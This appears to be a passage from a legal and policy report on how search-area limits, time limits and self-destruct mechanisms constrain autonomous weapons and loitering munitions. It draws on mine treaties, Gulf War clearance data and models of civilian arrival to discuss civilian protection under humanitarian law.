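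Her judgement about everything else in the area can also become outdated, since objects can stop being military objectives and civilians can arrive. The ICRC argues that a larger area and a longer operation make such changes more likely and greater in scale.

A rough calculation shows how area and search time combine. Suppose the ridge has 2 places where a change would alter the commander's judgement and the whole district has 30. Each place has a 5% chance per hour of such a change, independent of the others. Her photographs date from 06:00 and she activates the munition at 06:30. The chance that at least one such change has happened since the photographs were taken is 8% by the end of a 20-minute search of the ridge and 95% by the end of a 90-minute search of the district. Searching the district for only 20 minutes would lower the chance from 95% to 72%, while searching only the ridge for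 90 minutes would lower it to 19%. In this example, reducing the area helps more than shortening the search, partly because the photographs are already half an hour old at activation, however short the search is.

The law does not set a time after which an assessment expires. The ICRC says that commanders must collect and analyse up-to-date information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Sari cites a 2021 SIPRI study that left open how long an assessment stays valid after activation and whether anyone must keep it current. If the munition has no radio link, information that arrives after launch cannot change the attack, so the commander has to allow in advance for the assessment going out of date.

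### What a smaller area costs

A smaller area may not contain the target. Jacques accounts for this by multiplying the chance of success by the probability that the target is inside the area. Suppose a single radar has an 80% chance of being on the ridge and α is 0.005. A munition with perfect recognition that searches only the ridge would strike the radar 76% of the time and something else 6% of the time. If it searched the whole district on a route that ignored where the radar was likely to be, it would strike the radar 52% of the time and something else 48% of the time. Searching only the ridge is much better for everyone, except that the commander must accept a one-in-five chance that the radar is outside the search area.

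But if she has no idea where the radar is, cutting the area from 300 km² to 20 km² leaves less than a 7% chance that it is inside. In nearly all such searches, the munition will scan only things that are not radars. The risk per attack is lower than for the full district, but she might need many attacks to find the radar. A small area is useful when it is based on knowledge about the target, because an arbitrary cut mostly reduces the chance of success along with the danger.

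Kish and colleagues examined a munition that searches for a target whose rough position is known, starting at the most likely point and spiralling outwards. In one example using their formulas, α is 0.05, the munition recognises the target 80% of the time, and the target's position has a standard deviation (a measure of uncertainty) of 1 kilometre in each direction. If the munition stops at a radius of 2 kilometres, it hits the target 56% of the time and something else 27% of the time. Extending the search to 5 kilometres makes the area more than six times as large. This increases the chance of hitting the target only to 61%, but increases the chance of hitting something else to 39%.

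Their own example is more extreme. The search radius was ten times the standard deviation, and they required the chance of a wrongful attack to stay below 20%. To meet that limit, a fixed threshold had to be so strict that the munition hit the target only 6% of the time. The munition did far better when it could effectively switch off its sensor beyond a certain distance. This gives a military reason for setting a boundary, though the radius was so large that almost any boundary would have helped.

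An army can also divide a large area among several munitions. With α = 0.05 and one target in 100 km², a single munition has a 20% chance of reaching the target. Ten munitions that each search their own 10 km² raise the chance to 79%. But the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 0.8 to about 3.8, even though each area is small, because the nine munitions with no target in their areas keep searching.

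### How much ground can one attack cover?

IHL requires commanders to judge each attack, so the meaning of "attack" might imply a rule against overly wide searches. Article 36 (2015) told a CCW meeting that an attack can include several uses of force but "must be bounded in time and space". It warned that increasing autonomy could broaden the concept until one human decision covered far too much. It proposed testing whether an attack is contained enough for the commander to gather and assess the information she needs about its military value, its legality and the danger to civilians.

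The lawyer Jonathan Kwik tried to define a single attack more precisely in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024). He argues that the law would rule out autonomous weapons entirely if every shot were a separate attack needing its own human judgement, and would permit a great deal of unsupervised killing if everything after one activation were a single attack. He prefers to count engagements that are close together in time and space as one attack.

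The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) illustrates Kwik's method for counting attacks with a commander who activates a weapon at noon against a tank platoon. The weapon fires 7 shots at 4 tanks. At 15:00, it fires 6 shots at 4 tanks that are guarding a city's main routes. Counting by shots gives 13 attacks, by tanks 8 and by activations 2. Kwik counts 5. The paper doesn't explain why, but presumably the platoon's tanks were close enough together to count as one attack, while the four tanks on different routes count separately.

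On Kwik's approach, the number of attacks determines how often the commander's duties to verify targets and cancel attacks arise, and which strikes she may weigh together when she assesses proportionality. If eight munitions hit radars ten kilometres and an hour apart, the strikes would probably be separate attacks by his definition. The ICRC would also count them separately, even where the commander may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation.

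Limiting the number of attacks does not limit the area a weapon searches. A single loitering munition can strike only once, so it makes at most one attack whether one counts shots, targets or activations, but it can still search 300 km². Grouping strikes by distance does not help to judge whether that area is too large, because there is only one strike. Article 36's test does help, because it depends on what the commander can find out about the whole area. However, the test sets no maximum area, and a well-informed army could justify a much larger one than a poorly informed army could.

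The law on bombardment prohibits attackers from treating clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single target. The ICRC notes that the CCW's 1996 protocol applies the same prohibition to mines. By analogy, a commander could not call "all the armoured vehicles in this town" a single objective and leave the weapon to find and attack them. The analogy is imperfect, because the rule is mainly meant to stop attackers from bombing everything between the objectives, whereas a munition that works properly strikes one vehicle at a time.

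The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says that limits on area and time can make the consequences of using an autonomous weapon more predictable, but that some uncertainty always remains because the weapon's surroundings trigger it. The paper distinguishes predictability, which is how well people can foresee a system's performance in a particular situation, from reliability, which is how often the system fails.

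### When the boundary is in the wrong place

A boundary on a map limits where a munition can strike only if the munition can locate both itself and its target. A munition flying just inside the line, with a sensor range of 400 metres to either side, can detect vehicles beyond the boundary. It may also begin an attack on a moving lorry inside the area and hit it after it has left. The software therefore has to check the target's expected position at impact, and the commander has to add a margin for the explosion.

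The munitions that Gillen and Schulz describe find their position with satellite navigation and an inertial system. The inertial system measures acceleration and rotation, and uses them to calculate how far the munition has moved since its last known position. It needs no outside signal, so it keeps working if an enemy jams the satellite signals. But small measurement errors add up, so the calculated position drifts from the true one.

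Suppose that after half an hour of jamming the munition could be 1 kilometre from the position its software calculates. If the staff have confined it to the ridge, a rectangle of 5 kilometres by 4, it could be searching anywhere in a rectangle of 7 by 6, which is 42 km² instead of 20. The same drift would enlarge the 300 km² district by only about a quarter. To be sure that the munition stayed on the ridge, the staff would have to program an inner rectangle of 3 kilometres by 2, less than a third of the ridge. Drift therefore makes small search areas less reliable as a limit than large ones, although small areas best limit the other risks. A shorter search helps because the error has less time to grow.

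Spoofing is harder to allow for than jamming. A jammed receiver usually loses its signal, which the software can detect, but a spoofed receiver gets a false signal that looks genuine, and the enemy then decides how far the boundary moves. Comparing the satellite position with the inertial one can reveal a sudden jump, but a slow shift may look like ordinary drift. A commander who knows that the enemy interferes with navigation near the ridge cannot simply assume that the munition will keep to the boundary shown on her screen.

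Designers can make the munition lock its attack function, and possibly destroy itself, once its position becomes too uncertain. This would fit the American directive's rule on geographic limits, but the enemy could protect the radars with a jammer instead of hiding them. An air force that has sent the munition because the enemy is jamming its radio links will be tempted to let the search continue, even though the boundary becomes less reliable every minute.

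## What do the self-destruct rules for mines show about time limits?

Mines are the oldest weapons that their targets trigger, and states have put time limits on them for more than a century. Whoever lays a mine chooses its location and type of trigger but not when it explodes. Because a mine usually stays in one place and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, its designers can limit little besides its trigger and how long it remains dangerous. Mines therefore show what a time limit achieves with almost no other limits in place, and how often the mechanism that enforces it fails.

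### One hour at sea

In 1907, governments meeting at The Hague adopted a convention on naval contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Its preamble, in the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, accepts that a ban was impossible and aims instead to make peaceful shipping safer. Hague Convention VIII lays down when three kinds of weapon must become harmless:

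- an unanchored mine, at most one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it;
- an anchored mine, as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring;
- a torpedo, once it has missed its target.

Only the rule for unanchored mines sets a time limit, and the hour starts when control of the mine ends. A crew could watch over a drifting mine all day, and the hour would begin only when they left. The other two rules take effect when a mine is no longer where its user put it or when a torpedo misses its target.

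The convention sets no specific time limit for anchored mines that stay in place. Governments promise to "do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time". If they stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

The convention applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on its history, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in a war. Its wording also leaves out modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

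In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, drifting mines appeared in the western Black Sea, and Turkish and Romanian navy divers made several safe. Russia said that Ukrainian mines had broken loose from their anchors, while Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift on purpose. Under the 1907 standard, mines that broke loose should have become harmless immediately, and mines set adrift should have become harmless within an hour. A ship's captain could not rely on this, because a drifting mine looks the same whether its safety device has worked, has failed or never existed.

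### Thirty days, then 120

The CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, sets exact time limits for some land mines. It defines three ways for a munition to become harmless automatically. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, while a self-neutralisation mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it intact. Self-deactivation makes the munition inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. This is a good backup because it doesn't depend on anything working at the right moment, so the battery still runs down even if a broken timer stops the mine from destroying itself.

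The limits apply to anti-personnel mines fired by artillery or dropped from aircraft, which the protocol calls "remotely delivered". Designers must ensure that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 1,000 such mines and all of them arm, the protocol allows up to 100 to remain after 30 days, but only one to still work after 120. The backup must therefore disable at least 99 mines if 100 remain, or 19 if only 20 remain. In general, if *a* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *b* is the share of those in which the backup also fails, the protocol requires *a* ≤ 0.1 and *ab* ≤ 0.001.

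The 99 disabled mines still contain explosive, and a farmer who finds one cannot tell it from the mine that still works. Deminers have to treat all 100 as live. The 10% figure is therefore a better guide to how much clearance the land will need than the one-in-1,000 figure, which counts only mines that can still work as intended.

The figures apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines. An army that later finds 150 of 1,000 mines unexploded would have strong evidence of a bad design, but that count alone would not prove a breach. Under the protocol, both percentages cover only activated mines, so a mine that never armed is excluded.

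A thousand mines is a realistic number, since the US Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres, or about 0.13 square kilometres (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). The Army is testing an autonomous version.

Soldiers who lay anti-personnel mines by hand can either use mines that meet the same 30-day and 120-day standards or use mines with no time limit inside a marked perimeter. Military personnel must monitor the marked area, and a fence or other barrier must effectively keep civilians out. The soldiers must clear the mines before they leave, unless another state's forces take over both protecting and clearing the area. If enemy action forces the soldiers out, they are released from these duties until they regain the area, so the protection may lapse when fighting is heaviest.

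A further exception covers mines that throw fragments in a horizontal arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may place these on or above the ground without a marked and fenced perimeter for up to 72 hours if the mines are right next to the unit that laid them and military personnel watch the area to keep civilians out.

Under Amended Protocol II, how long a mine may stay in place depends on how much control soldiers keep over the area. Unfenced mines that nobody watches must meet the 30-day and 120-day standards. Mines that soldiers watch but have not fenced may stay for 72 hours without a self-destruct mechanism, and mines behind a fence may stay as long as the fence is guarded.

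The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines contains no figures. It requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The backup should make a mine stop working when the mine no longer serves its military purpose. States could also postpone applying the anti-personnel standards to older mines by up to nine years.

### What contractors found in Kuwait

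GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), by the US Congress's audit office, reports that American aircraft and artillery delivered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Most American types could be set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Defense Department said the mechanism was 99.99% reliable, citing proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines that left no live mines behind. At that rate, about 12 of the 118,000 would have failed to destroy themselves.

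Kuwait's government hired an American company, CMS, to clear one of the battlefield's seven sectors, an area of about 3,100 square kilometres. CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had not self-destructed.

In its reply to a draft of the audit, the Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. CMS had listed 746 RAAM anti-tank mines, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not resolve this serious discrepancy. But GAO notes that the department offered no alternative count, and that its own programme manager for mines, who visited the clearance work, had considered the company's records thorough and accurate.

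Even excluding all the RAAM mines, 1,231 failures remain, about a hundred times the expected number. Some Pentagon experts suggested that American forces might have used many thousands more mines than they recorded, but that would not explain so many failures. At a rate of one failure in 10,000, 1,231 failures would require more than 12 million mines, and American forces took only about 2.2 million to the region.

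The count implies that between 1% and 1.7% of the mines failed to self-destruct, depending on whether the RAAM mines are included. The true rate was probably higher, since some of the 118,000 mines presumably fell outside the one sector that CMS cleared. A 1998 Army manual gives a failure rate of 2% to 5%, though it also states that no mines should remain after the set time.

All these rates are below the 10% allowed by Amended Protocol II, which was adopted five years after the war. The mines performed far worse than their owner claimed but may still have met this later legal standard for self-destruction. Nobody established how many of the 1,977 could still function, so it is unknown whether they would have met the 120-day standard. Former CMS staff told GAO that they treated the mines as hazardous. They also thought they had seen some explode without any apparent trigger more than a year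 after the war, possibly because of the desert heat. If so, the explosive can remain dangerous after the battery has run out.

If 67,000 proving-ground tests left no live mines, that is enough to show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 22,000 mines would stay live, but only under the test conditions. Army field manuals warn that self-destructing mines are less reliable on sand, hillsides, snow and hard surfaces and among vegetation. In a later test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way. Only one was recorded as a dud that could explode, while 24 had never armed and one went off late. An Army study in 2000 put the dud rate of RAAM mines above 7% with short-duration fuzes and above 10% with long-duration ones.

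The Pentagon remained confident despite these findings. In 2020, officials cited a 6-in-a-million chance that an American anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period (The Washington Times, 2020).

The failure rate matters more as the time limit gets shorter. Suppose 5% of 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct and, in the worst case, stay live until their batteries die after 120 days. With a 30-day setting, the working mines create 28,500 days of danger (950 mines for 30 days each), and the 50 failures add 6,000. With a 4-hour setting, the working mines create only about 158 days of danger, but the failures still add 6,000. Making the setting 180 times shorter therefore cuts the total danger by a factor of less than six, because the failures account for almost all of what remains. At that point, a better backup would protect people more than a shorter timer.

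Records matter too, because people can use a time limit to plan a safe route only if they know where the mines are and when their timers started. According to one Army report that GAO cites, the Air Force flew more than 35 missions with air-dropped Gator mines without reporting or recording them. American ground units then drove through minefields they didn't know existed. Bomb disposal teams waited 22 days before dealing with unexploded Gators, which is the longest self-destruct setting, 15 days, plus a margin of about half that.

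The harm that the failed mines caused is uncertain. Mines killed or injured 81 American service members in the war, and the services attributed none of these casualties to American mines. For another 142 casualties, the services could not identify the type of mine or other munition that caused them. GAO did not examine harm to civilians after the war.

### Why the Mine Ban Treaty makes no exception

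In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), the campaigners behind it wanted a ban with no exceptions. They had watched talks in the CCW produce only modest restrictions, because the states that used mines most could block anything stronger.

The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* makes two objections to self-destructing mines that help explain this choice. The first is that the mechanisms fail, and nobody can reliably predict how often because the American stocks date from 1997 or earlier. New mines and regular testing could partly address this. The second is that a mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a child while it is active, whether that lasts days or weeks. Self-destruction reduces the harm mines do after a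 battle, but even with a perfect timer, a mine set for four hours can kill a child in the first hour.

A complete ban is also easier to check. An inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a member's stockpile needs to know only whether the treaty allows the member to keep it for training, not whether its timer and battery meet a standard.

The ban has recently lost five members. Landmine Monitor (2025), a research report by the campaign against mines, counted 166 member states. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five are still bound by Amended Protocol II, so its 30-day and 120-day limits now matter much more to them than they did under the ban.

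Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended during the war, but the other members say the treaty does not allow this. UN News (2025) reported signs that Ukraine had laid new mines, some apparently by drone, though the extent was unclear. It also reported that Russia, which never joined the treaty, had used mines extensively.

Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) and Global Rift. At least 84% were civilians. These totals do not separate mines with self-destruct mechanisms from those without, so they don't show how many people a time limit might have saved.

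The United States never joined the ban, but under President Biden it restricted its anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, as the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon* explains. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth cancelled that policy on 2 December 2025. The interim policy of the Department of War (2025), formerly the Defense Department, has no express geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise mine use in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. It applies until the secretary signs a permanent policy. Hegseth wanted a proposal for that policy within 90 days.

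The interim policy keeps a strict time limit. Every mine, including anti-vehicle mines and those that soldiers lay by hand, must self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup, which goes beyond Amended Protocol II. According to the policy, mines that "reliably" self-destruct and self-deactivate "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". The time limit thus helps to justify lifting the limit on area. If the mechanisms fail as often as the Army's manual indicated, failed mines will need clearing in more places. The policy requires the services to keep testing the reliability of mechanisms in the stockpile, which is sensible given their age.

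### What carries over to a weapon that searches

The December 2025 rolling text mentioned the same three mechanisms for autonomous weapons, and the basic principle carries over from mines. The weapon should become harmless by default, without needing a signal or a person to remember it. A timer with its own clock suits this because jamming cannot stop it and, unlike the boundary of a search area, it doesn't depend on the weapon's estimate of its position. A timer that relied on satellite signals would lose this advantage, since an enemy who can falsify the position may also be able to falsify the time.

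The Hague rules suggest which events should start a time limit or end an attack. An autonomous weapon's time limit normally runs from activation, so a munition with a 90-minute search time that loses its radio link after 10 minutes may search for another 80. Under a rule like the one for unanchored mines, a shorter limit would start when the link failed. That would protect people from an attack that nobody can stop, but it would let the enemy cut the attack short by jamming the link. Such a rule would make little sense for a Harpy launched without a link, because the user stops controlling it at launch.

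The rule for anchored mines corresponds to locking the attack function as soon as the munition leaves its area. Under the torpedo rule, a torpedo that misses must become harmless, but a Harpy whose target stops transmitting resumes its search, exposing the rest of the area to another attempted strike.

A drone needs a backup as much as a mine does. Fuel or battery power is a partial backup, because the search must end when it runs out. But the fuel may last much longer than the permitted search. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions with a 20-minute limit, the timer fails in 2% of them, and each carries enough fuel for nine hours after activation. The 980 with working timers search for a total of about 327 hours, and the 20 failures could add 180 hours. If the army loads only enough fuel for one hour, the failures add at most 20 hours. Less fuel makes the limit more dependable, but it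 leaves less for flying to a safe place afterwards.

When a drone runs out of fuel, it stops searching, but its warhead stays live. If it falls into a field, it endangers whoever finds it, like a mine that failed to self-destruct, so it also needs a mechanism that makes the warhead safe. Self-destruction leaves little for the enemy to recover, but the drone may be over a village when the time runs out. Self-neutralisation avoids that explosion but leaves a wreck full of explosive. The choice is harder than it is for a mine, which destroys itself where it lies, because the drone moves. Its program should probably send it to an empty place before either mechanism activates.

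A permitted failure rate is useful only if somebody tests whether weapons meet it. To show with 95% confidence that a shutdown mechanism fails less than once in 1,000 times, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row. Few armies would destroy 3,000 expensive munitions in tests, but they can test the timer and the fuze lock repeatedly without a warhead. The Gulf War record suggests that test conditions matter at least as much as the number of tests. For a drone, those conditions would include cold batteries, jamming, damage from gunfire and a processor crash mid-attack.

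The protocol's link between time and control also seems worth copying. An autonomous gun on a fenced and guarded site could have a much longer time limit than a munition that searches open country without a radio link. Setting these limits would require an accurate account of what guards or operators can do. A guard watching a fence controls who enters a minefield, but an operator watching a screen may see very little of the area under a drone.

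The specific time limits in the mine rules do not transfer to autonomous weapons. A 30-day limit would not restrict a munition that can fly for only 90 minutes or nine hours. Even under the one-hour limit of 1907, the fast munition in the earlier calculations could search 216 square kilometres in 45 minutes, about 1,700 times the area that one Volcano load covers.

Self-destruct limits for mines and search-time limits also have different purposes. The 30-day limit for mines is meant to stop them from killing people long after the battle, and it doesn't require the commander's information to stay accurate for 30 days. A search-time limit is meant to end the attack before the commander's judgement about the area goes out of date. The mine rules show that states can agree on a figure and that engineers can build mechanisms to meet it, but they don't show that an attack remains lawful until the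 timer runs out.

A drone that lands beside a road, switches off its motors and waits for a vehicle might last for days on one battery, much like a mine with a camera. A 30-day limit would restrict such a weapon, though it would probably be far too long. The drone might also count as a mine under Amended Protocol II, whose definition covers munitions placed on or near the ground and set off by the presence or proximity of a vehicle. Its owners could argue that software, not the vehicle, triggers the attack. If states accept that argument, an army could avoid the existing rules on recording, warning and clearance for mines by adding a camera and a motor to a mine.

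## What happens when civilians enter the area after activation?

A timer ends a search at a set moment, regardless of what happens before then. Suppose the commander in the air-defence radar example confines one munition to the ridge, which looks empty in the 06:00 photographs, and activates it at 06:30 for 90 minutes. She has judged that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the value of destroying a radar. At 06:50 a family returns to a farmhouse on the ridge. At 07:10 a radar beside the farmhouse switches on, and the munition dives, because the family's return doesn't change the pulses its receiver picks up.

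The civilians' arrival changes the harm the strike will cause, but the target is still a military radar, so limiting the weapon to a narrow target type would not have prevented this. Civilians who arrive after activation can also be endangered if the weapon misidentifies their vehicle as a target, as in the search-area model. A munition that uses a camera to find vehicles poses both dangers, while one that homes in on radar signals mainly endangers people near a transmitter.

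### How soon will somebody arrive?

In a simple model, civilians enter the area at random and independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per hour. If one enters every two hours on average, λ is 0.5. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λ*t*).

| Time since the area was empty | Chance that at least one civilian has entered |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.1% |
| 20 minutes | 15% |
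| 90 minutes | 53% |
| 6 hours | 95% |
| 9 hours | 99% |

An artillery submunition searches for roughly ten seconds as it falls, while Harpy can fly for nine hours. The time in which civilians could enter should be counted from the last reliable look at the area, which may be well before activation. If the last photographs were taken at 06:00 and a 20-minute search starts at 06:30, the search ends 50 minutes after the photographs, when the chance that a civilian has entered is 34%. A new look at 06:30 would reduce that chance to 15%.

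Most arrivals would not lead to a casualty. A circle with a radius of 50 metres covers only about 1/2,500 of the 20-square-kilometre ridge, so a person at a random spot would very probably be outside it. Visitors also leave, and if each stays for an hour on average, there is a 95% chance that somebody enters within six hours but only about a 39% chance that somebody is on the ridge at the end of that time.

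But people use roads, buildings and wells, and soldiers often use the same ones. Somebody who arrives on the ridge is therefore likely to be much closer to a radar than if they stood at a random spot, as the one-in-2,500 figure assumes.

Civilians also do not arrive at random times. Suppose an average of one arrives every two hours, or 12 a day, but a curfew keeps everyone at home until 07:00 and half of the day's arrivals come in the hour after it ends. There would be no arrivals during a 20-minute search that starts at 06:30, but an 86% chance of at least one during a search of the same length that starts at 07:00.

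People who flee tend to travel together, so arrivals are less frequent but involve more people. If civilians come in families of four, with one family every eight hours on average, the chance of any arrival in 20 minutes is only 4%, but four people would be at risk at once. Many of them may return home together when the shelling stops. The attack's own explosions may also drive people out of their houses or bring neighbours to help. A commander who relies only on the average arrival rate could badly misjudge the risk, especially near a town, where people come and go all day. Knowing the curfew hours and the local roads can allow a much better estimate than the formula gives.

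### The duty to cancel or suspend

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to call off or pause an attack once "it becomes apparent" that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the strike would be disproportionate.

The commander can sometimes lawfully continue an attack after a civilian arrives. One person 300 metres from the radar may not change her assessment, while a family next to it may make the strike unlawful. Attackers must also take constant care to spare civilians and do what is feasible to minimise harm, so she may have to pause even when the harm would not be excessive. The pause can be short, since somebody walking at 5 kilometres per hour crosses a circle 200 metres wide in less than two and a half minutes.

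It is unclear what the duty to cancel or suspend an attack requires when nobody is watching the area. On a narrow reading, the duty never arises if no one sees the civilians, because nothing has become apparent. An army could then avoid the duty by not looking. The ICRC argues that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, and it cites the continuing duty to cancel or suspend as evidence. The commander must also keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible.

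The ICRC describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, and stopping an artillery shell in flight is not feasible. Gunners therefore don't break the law merely because a cyclist turns into the road during the 70 seconds before their shell lands. For weapons that can't be recalled, the dispute is mostly about whether the commander may choose one in the first place.

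One view is that the commander's judgement at activation is enough if it was reasonable. The law assesses commanders on the information available to them at the time, and they have always used weapons that they could not call back. In a United Nations transcript of the GGE's discussions, a delegate objected to a proposal that people keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". The delegate thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully.

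The air-defence example is a good argument against requiring a person to approve or veto each shot, but a weaker one against requiring any ability to intervene, because a crew can still switch off the whole system when they see an airliner approaching. It also has little bearing on a munition that searches for six hours, because the time to intervene shrinks to seconds only once the munition begins its dive.

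The opposing view is that the user must remain able to intervene, which is why the ICRC asks for supervision and timely deactivation. It adds that the duty of precautions may in some circumstances require an army to choose an autonomous weapon it can stop over one it cannot, if both are available. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the GGE text's reference to the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

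Even the ICRC does not treat this ability as essential, because it accepts self-destruction or self-neutralisation as a fallback. The fallback protects people who arrive after the attack should have ended, but not a family that arrives 20 minutes into a 90-minute search.

The two views should often lead to the same decision when arrivals are predictable. If the commander knows that somebody walks onto the ridge every two hours, she must expect somebody to enter during a six-hour search, and she can't reasonably call the arrival an unforeseen change later. If she can't recall the munition, she has to take the expected arrivals into account before activating it, and that may rule out the longer search on either view.

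The two views differ more over arrivals that nobody could have predicted, such as refugees from a town that came under attack that morning. Suppose the commander's staff see the refugees through another aircraft's camera but cannot stop the munition. On the first view, the attack remains lawful if her judgement at activation was reasonable. On the second, she may already have broken the law by choosing this munition when she could have used one that her staff could stop.

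The second view seems closer to the purpose of Article 57(2)(b), which would protect few people if attackers could freely choose weapons that made it impossible to cancel an attack. But it has to allow weapons that search for only a few seconds. States have not agreed on which view is correct.

### What could protect people who arrive

Live surveillance with recall comes closest to what the article describes, because a person sees the family and stops the attack. It requires a camera that covers the surroundings of every possible target, an attentive operator with the authority to abort, a working radio link, and a munition that can break off its dive. All of these have to work before impact. If the dive lasts 15 seconds, the operator takes 5 seconds to notice a person and 5 to decide, and the command takes 2 to arrive, the munition has 3 seconds left to turn away.

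Suppose the camera covers 90% of the relevant ground, the operator notices 90% of the people it shows, and the link works 80% of the time. If these failures are independent, the operator can recall the weapon for about 65% of arrivals. The chance that at least one civilian enters during 90 minutes and the operator cannot recall the weapon then falls from 53% to 23%. In practice the failures may not be independent, since jamming can cut the link for the whole search. An air force may have chosen an autonomous weapon because it expected jamming.

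Engineers could make the munition disable its attack function whenever the link failed, much as a drifting mine must become harmless after its user loses control of it. Jamming would then interrupt the attack instead of preventing anyone from calling it off, though it would also protect the radars.

An onboard check for people doesn't need a link. The munition would carry a camera as well as a radio receiver, and its software would abort the dive if it recognised a person near the target. However, the camera can't see people inside the farmhouse, under trees or in a closed vehicle. If half the people on the ridge are hidden, software that recognises 95% of those in the open would miss more than half of the people there.

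A munition that aborts for any person it detects will rarely attack a radar with its crew around it, and the enemy could protect the radar by keeping people beside it. Software that has to ignore soldiers and stop only for civilians raises the difficulties that led the ICRC to oppose target profiles of people. It would also need a rule for how much harm is acceptable, which is a form of the proportionality judgement. A crude rule to abort for any visible person avoids that judgement and errs on the side of safety. The ICRC does not accept that technical features such as sensor-based fuzes alone fulfil the duty of precautions, so the commander would still have to plan for people the camera misses.

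Warnings are meant to keep civilians away. The law requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. For a warning to work, people must receive it, believe it and have somewhere safe to go. A warning about the ridge would also reach the radar crews, who would move. A general notice to stay off certain roads at night reveals less, but people may ignore it or have no choice but to use the roads. In a scenario that Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, civilians keep using a contested road despite repeated advisories because they have fields to work and markets to reach.

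Civilians who stay after a warning keep their legal protection, but staff officers may start to assume that anyone still in the area must be an enemy. A warning can also send families down the road the munition is searching, if the attack begins before they have got clear. The ICRC argues that if an autonomous weapon makes an effective warning impossible, the rules may require the attacker to use another feasible weapon that would allow a warning and so reduce civilian harm.

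An exclusion zone is more reliable than a warning if someone enforces it. The ridge's boundary is 18 kilometres long, so guarding it with posts 500 metres apart would take 36 posts. The whole district would need 140. An army can do this around its own base, but an air force attacking behind enemy lines has no guards on the ground. It can declare a zone on a map, but without enforcement the zone is little more than a warning.

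A short search time requires no cooperation from civilians and no radio link. In the model, the search would have to end about six minutes after the last look at the area to keep the chance of an arrival below 5%, and just over one minute after it to keep the chance below 1%. A radar that transmits only now and then is hard to find in so little time, so the commander will probably have to try again. If nobody looks at the ridge between searches, four 20-minute searches have the same 49% chance of an arrival as one 80-minute search. The shorter searches help when somebody checks the ridge before each one and waits if people are there.

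The commander can also delay activation. The munition flies to the ridge with its attack function locked, and a person unlocks it after checking the area again. Unlocking it takes only a brief radio link, and the munition stays locked if that link fails, whereas nobody can recall a munition that loses its link during an active search. Delay works well with a short search, since the staff could wait until a radar transmits, check its surroundings and then give the munition a few minutes to find it. But the radar may stop transmitting before they finish checking, and the munition uses fuel while it circles.

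A person has to make the later decision. If a timer unlocks the munition at 07:00 without anyone checking the ridge, activation happened at launch, because no human decision came between launch and a strike. The delay would only make the commander's information older.

### A convoy in the Lambda Pass

Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a case in which these remedies conflict. In their fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta, Alpha's sensors detect a Beta convoy before dawn, carrying munitions and heavy equipment towards the Lambda Pass, a tight valley with steep switchbacks and dense forest. The area has scattered houses, people sometimes pass on foot, and light commercial vehicles carry goods between isolated communities. Alpha is allowed to attack only positively identified military objectives associated with the convoy. The convoy may soon reach steep terrain where Alpha can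 see very little from above, and a strike there may be impossible without substantial risk or delay.

Users of the scenario can vary the conditions. In the favourable versions, visibility is good, there is little electronic interference and few civilians are near the road. In the adverse ones, fog thickens, ridgelines obstruct the radar, interference cuts the data link, and people live and walk near the route. Under adverse time pressure, the convoy enters the hidden terrain, where stopping it becomes infeasible "unless conducted with autonomous systems". The scenario's designers ask, among other things, whether the weapon can abort when it detects civilians, and what would keep the proportionality assessment valid until immediately before each strike. They offer no opinion on whether such a strike would be lawful.

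Under favourable conditions, Alpha could watch the road and recall the weapon. But an operator who can see the trucks that clearly could probably select them as targets directly, so Alpha would have little need for an autonomous weapon. The weapon is most useful to Alpha once the convoy is in the upper pass, but Alpha is also least able to protect people who arrive there, because the terrain hides anyone walking beside the convoy and interference can prevent a recall.

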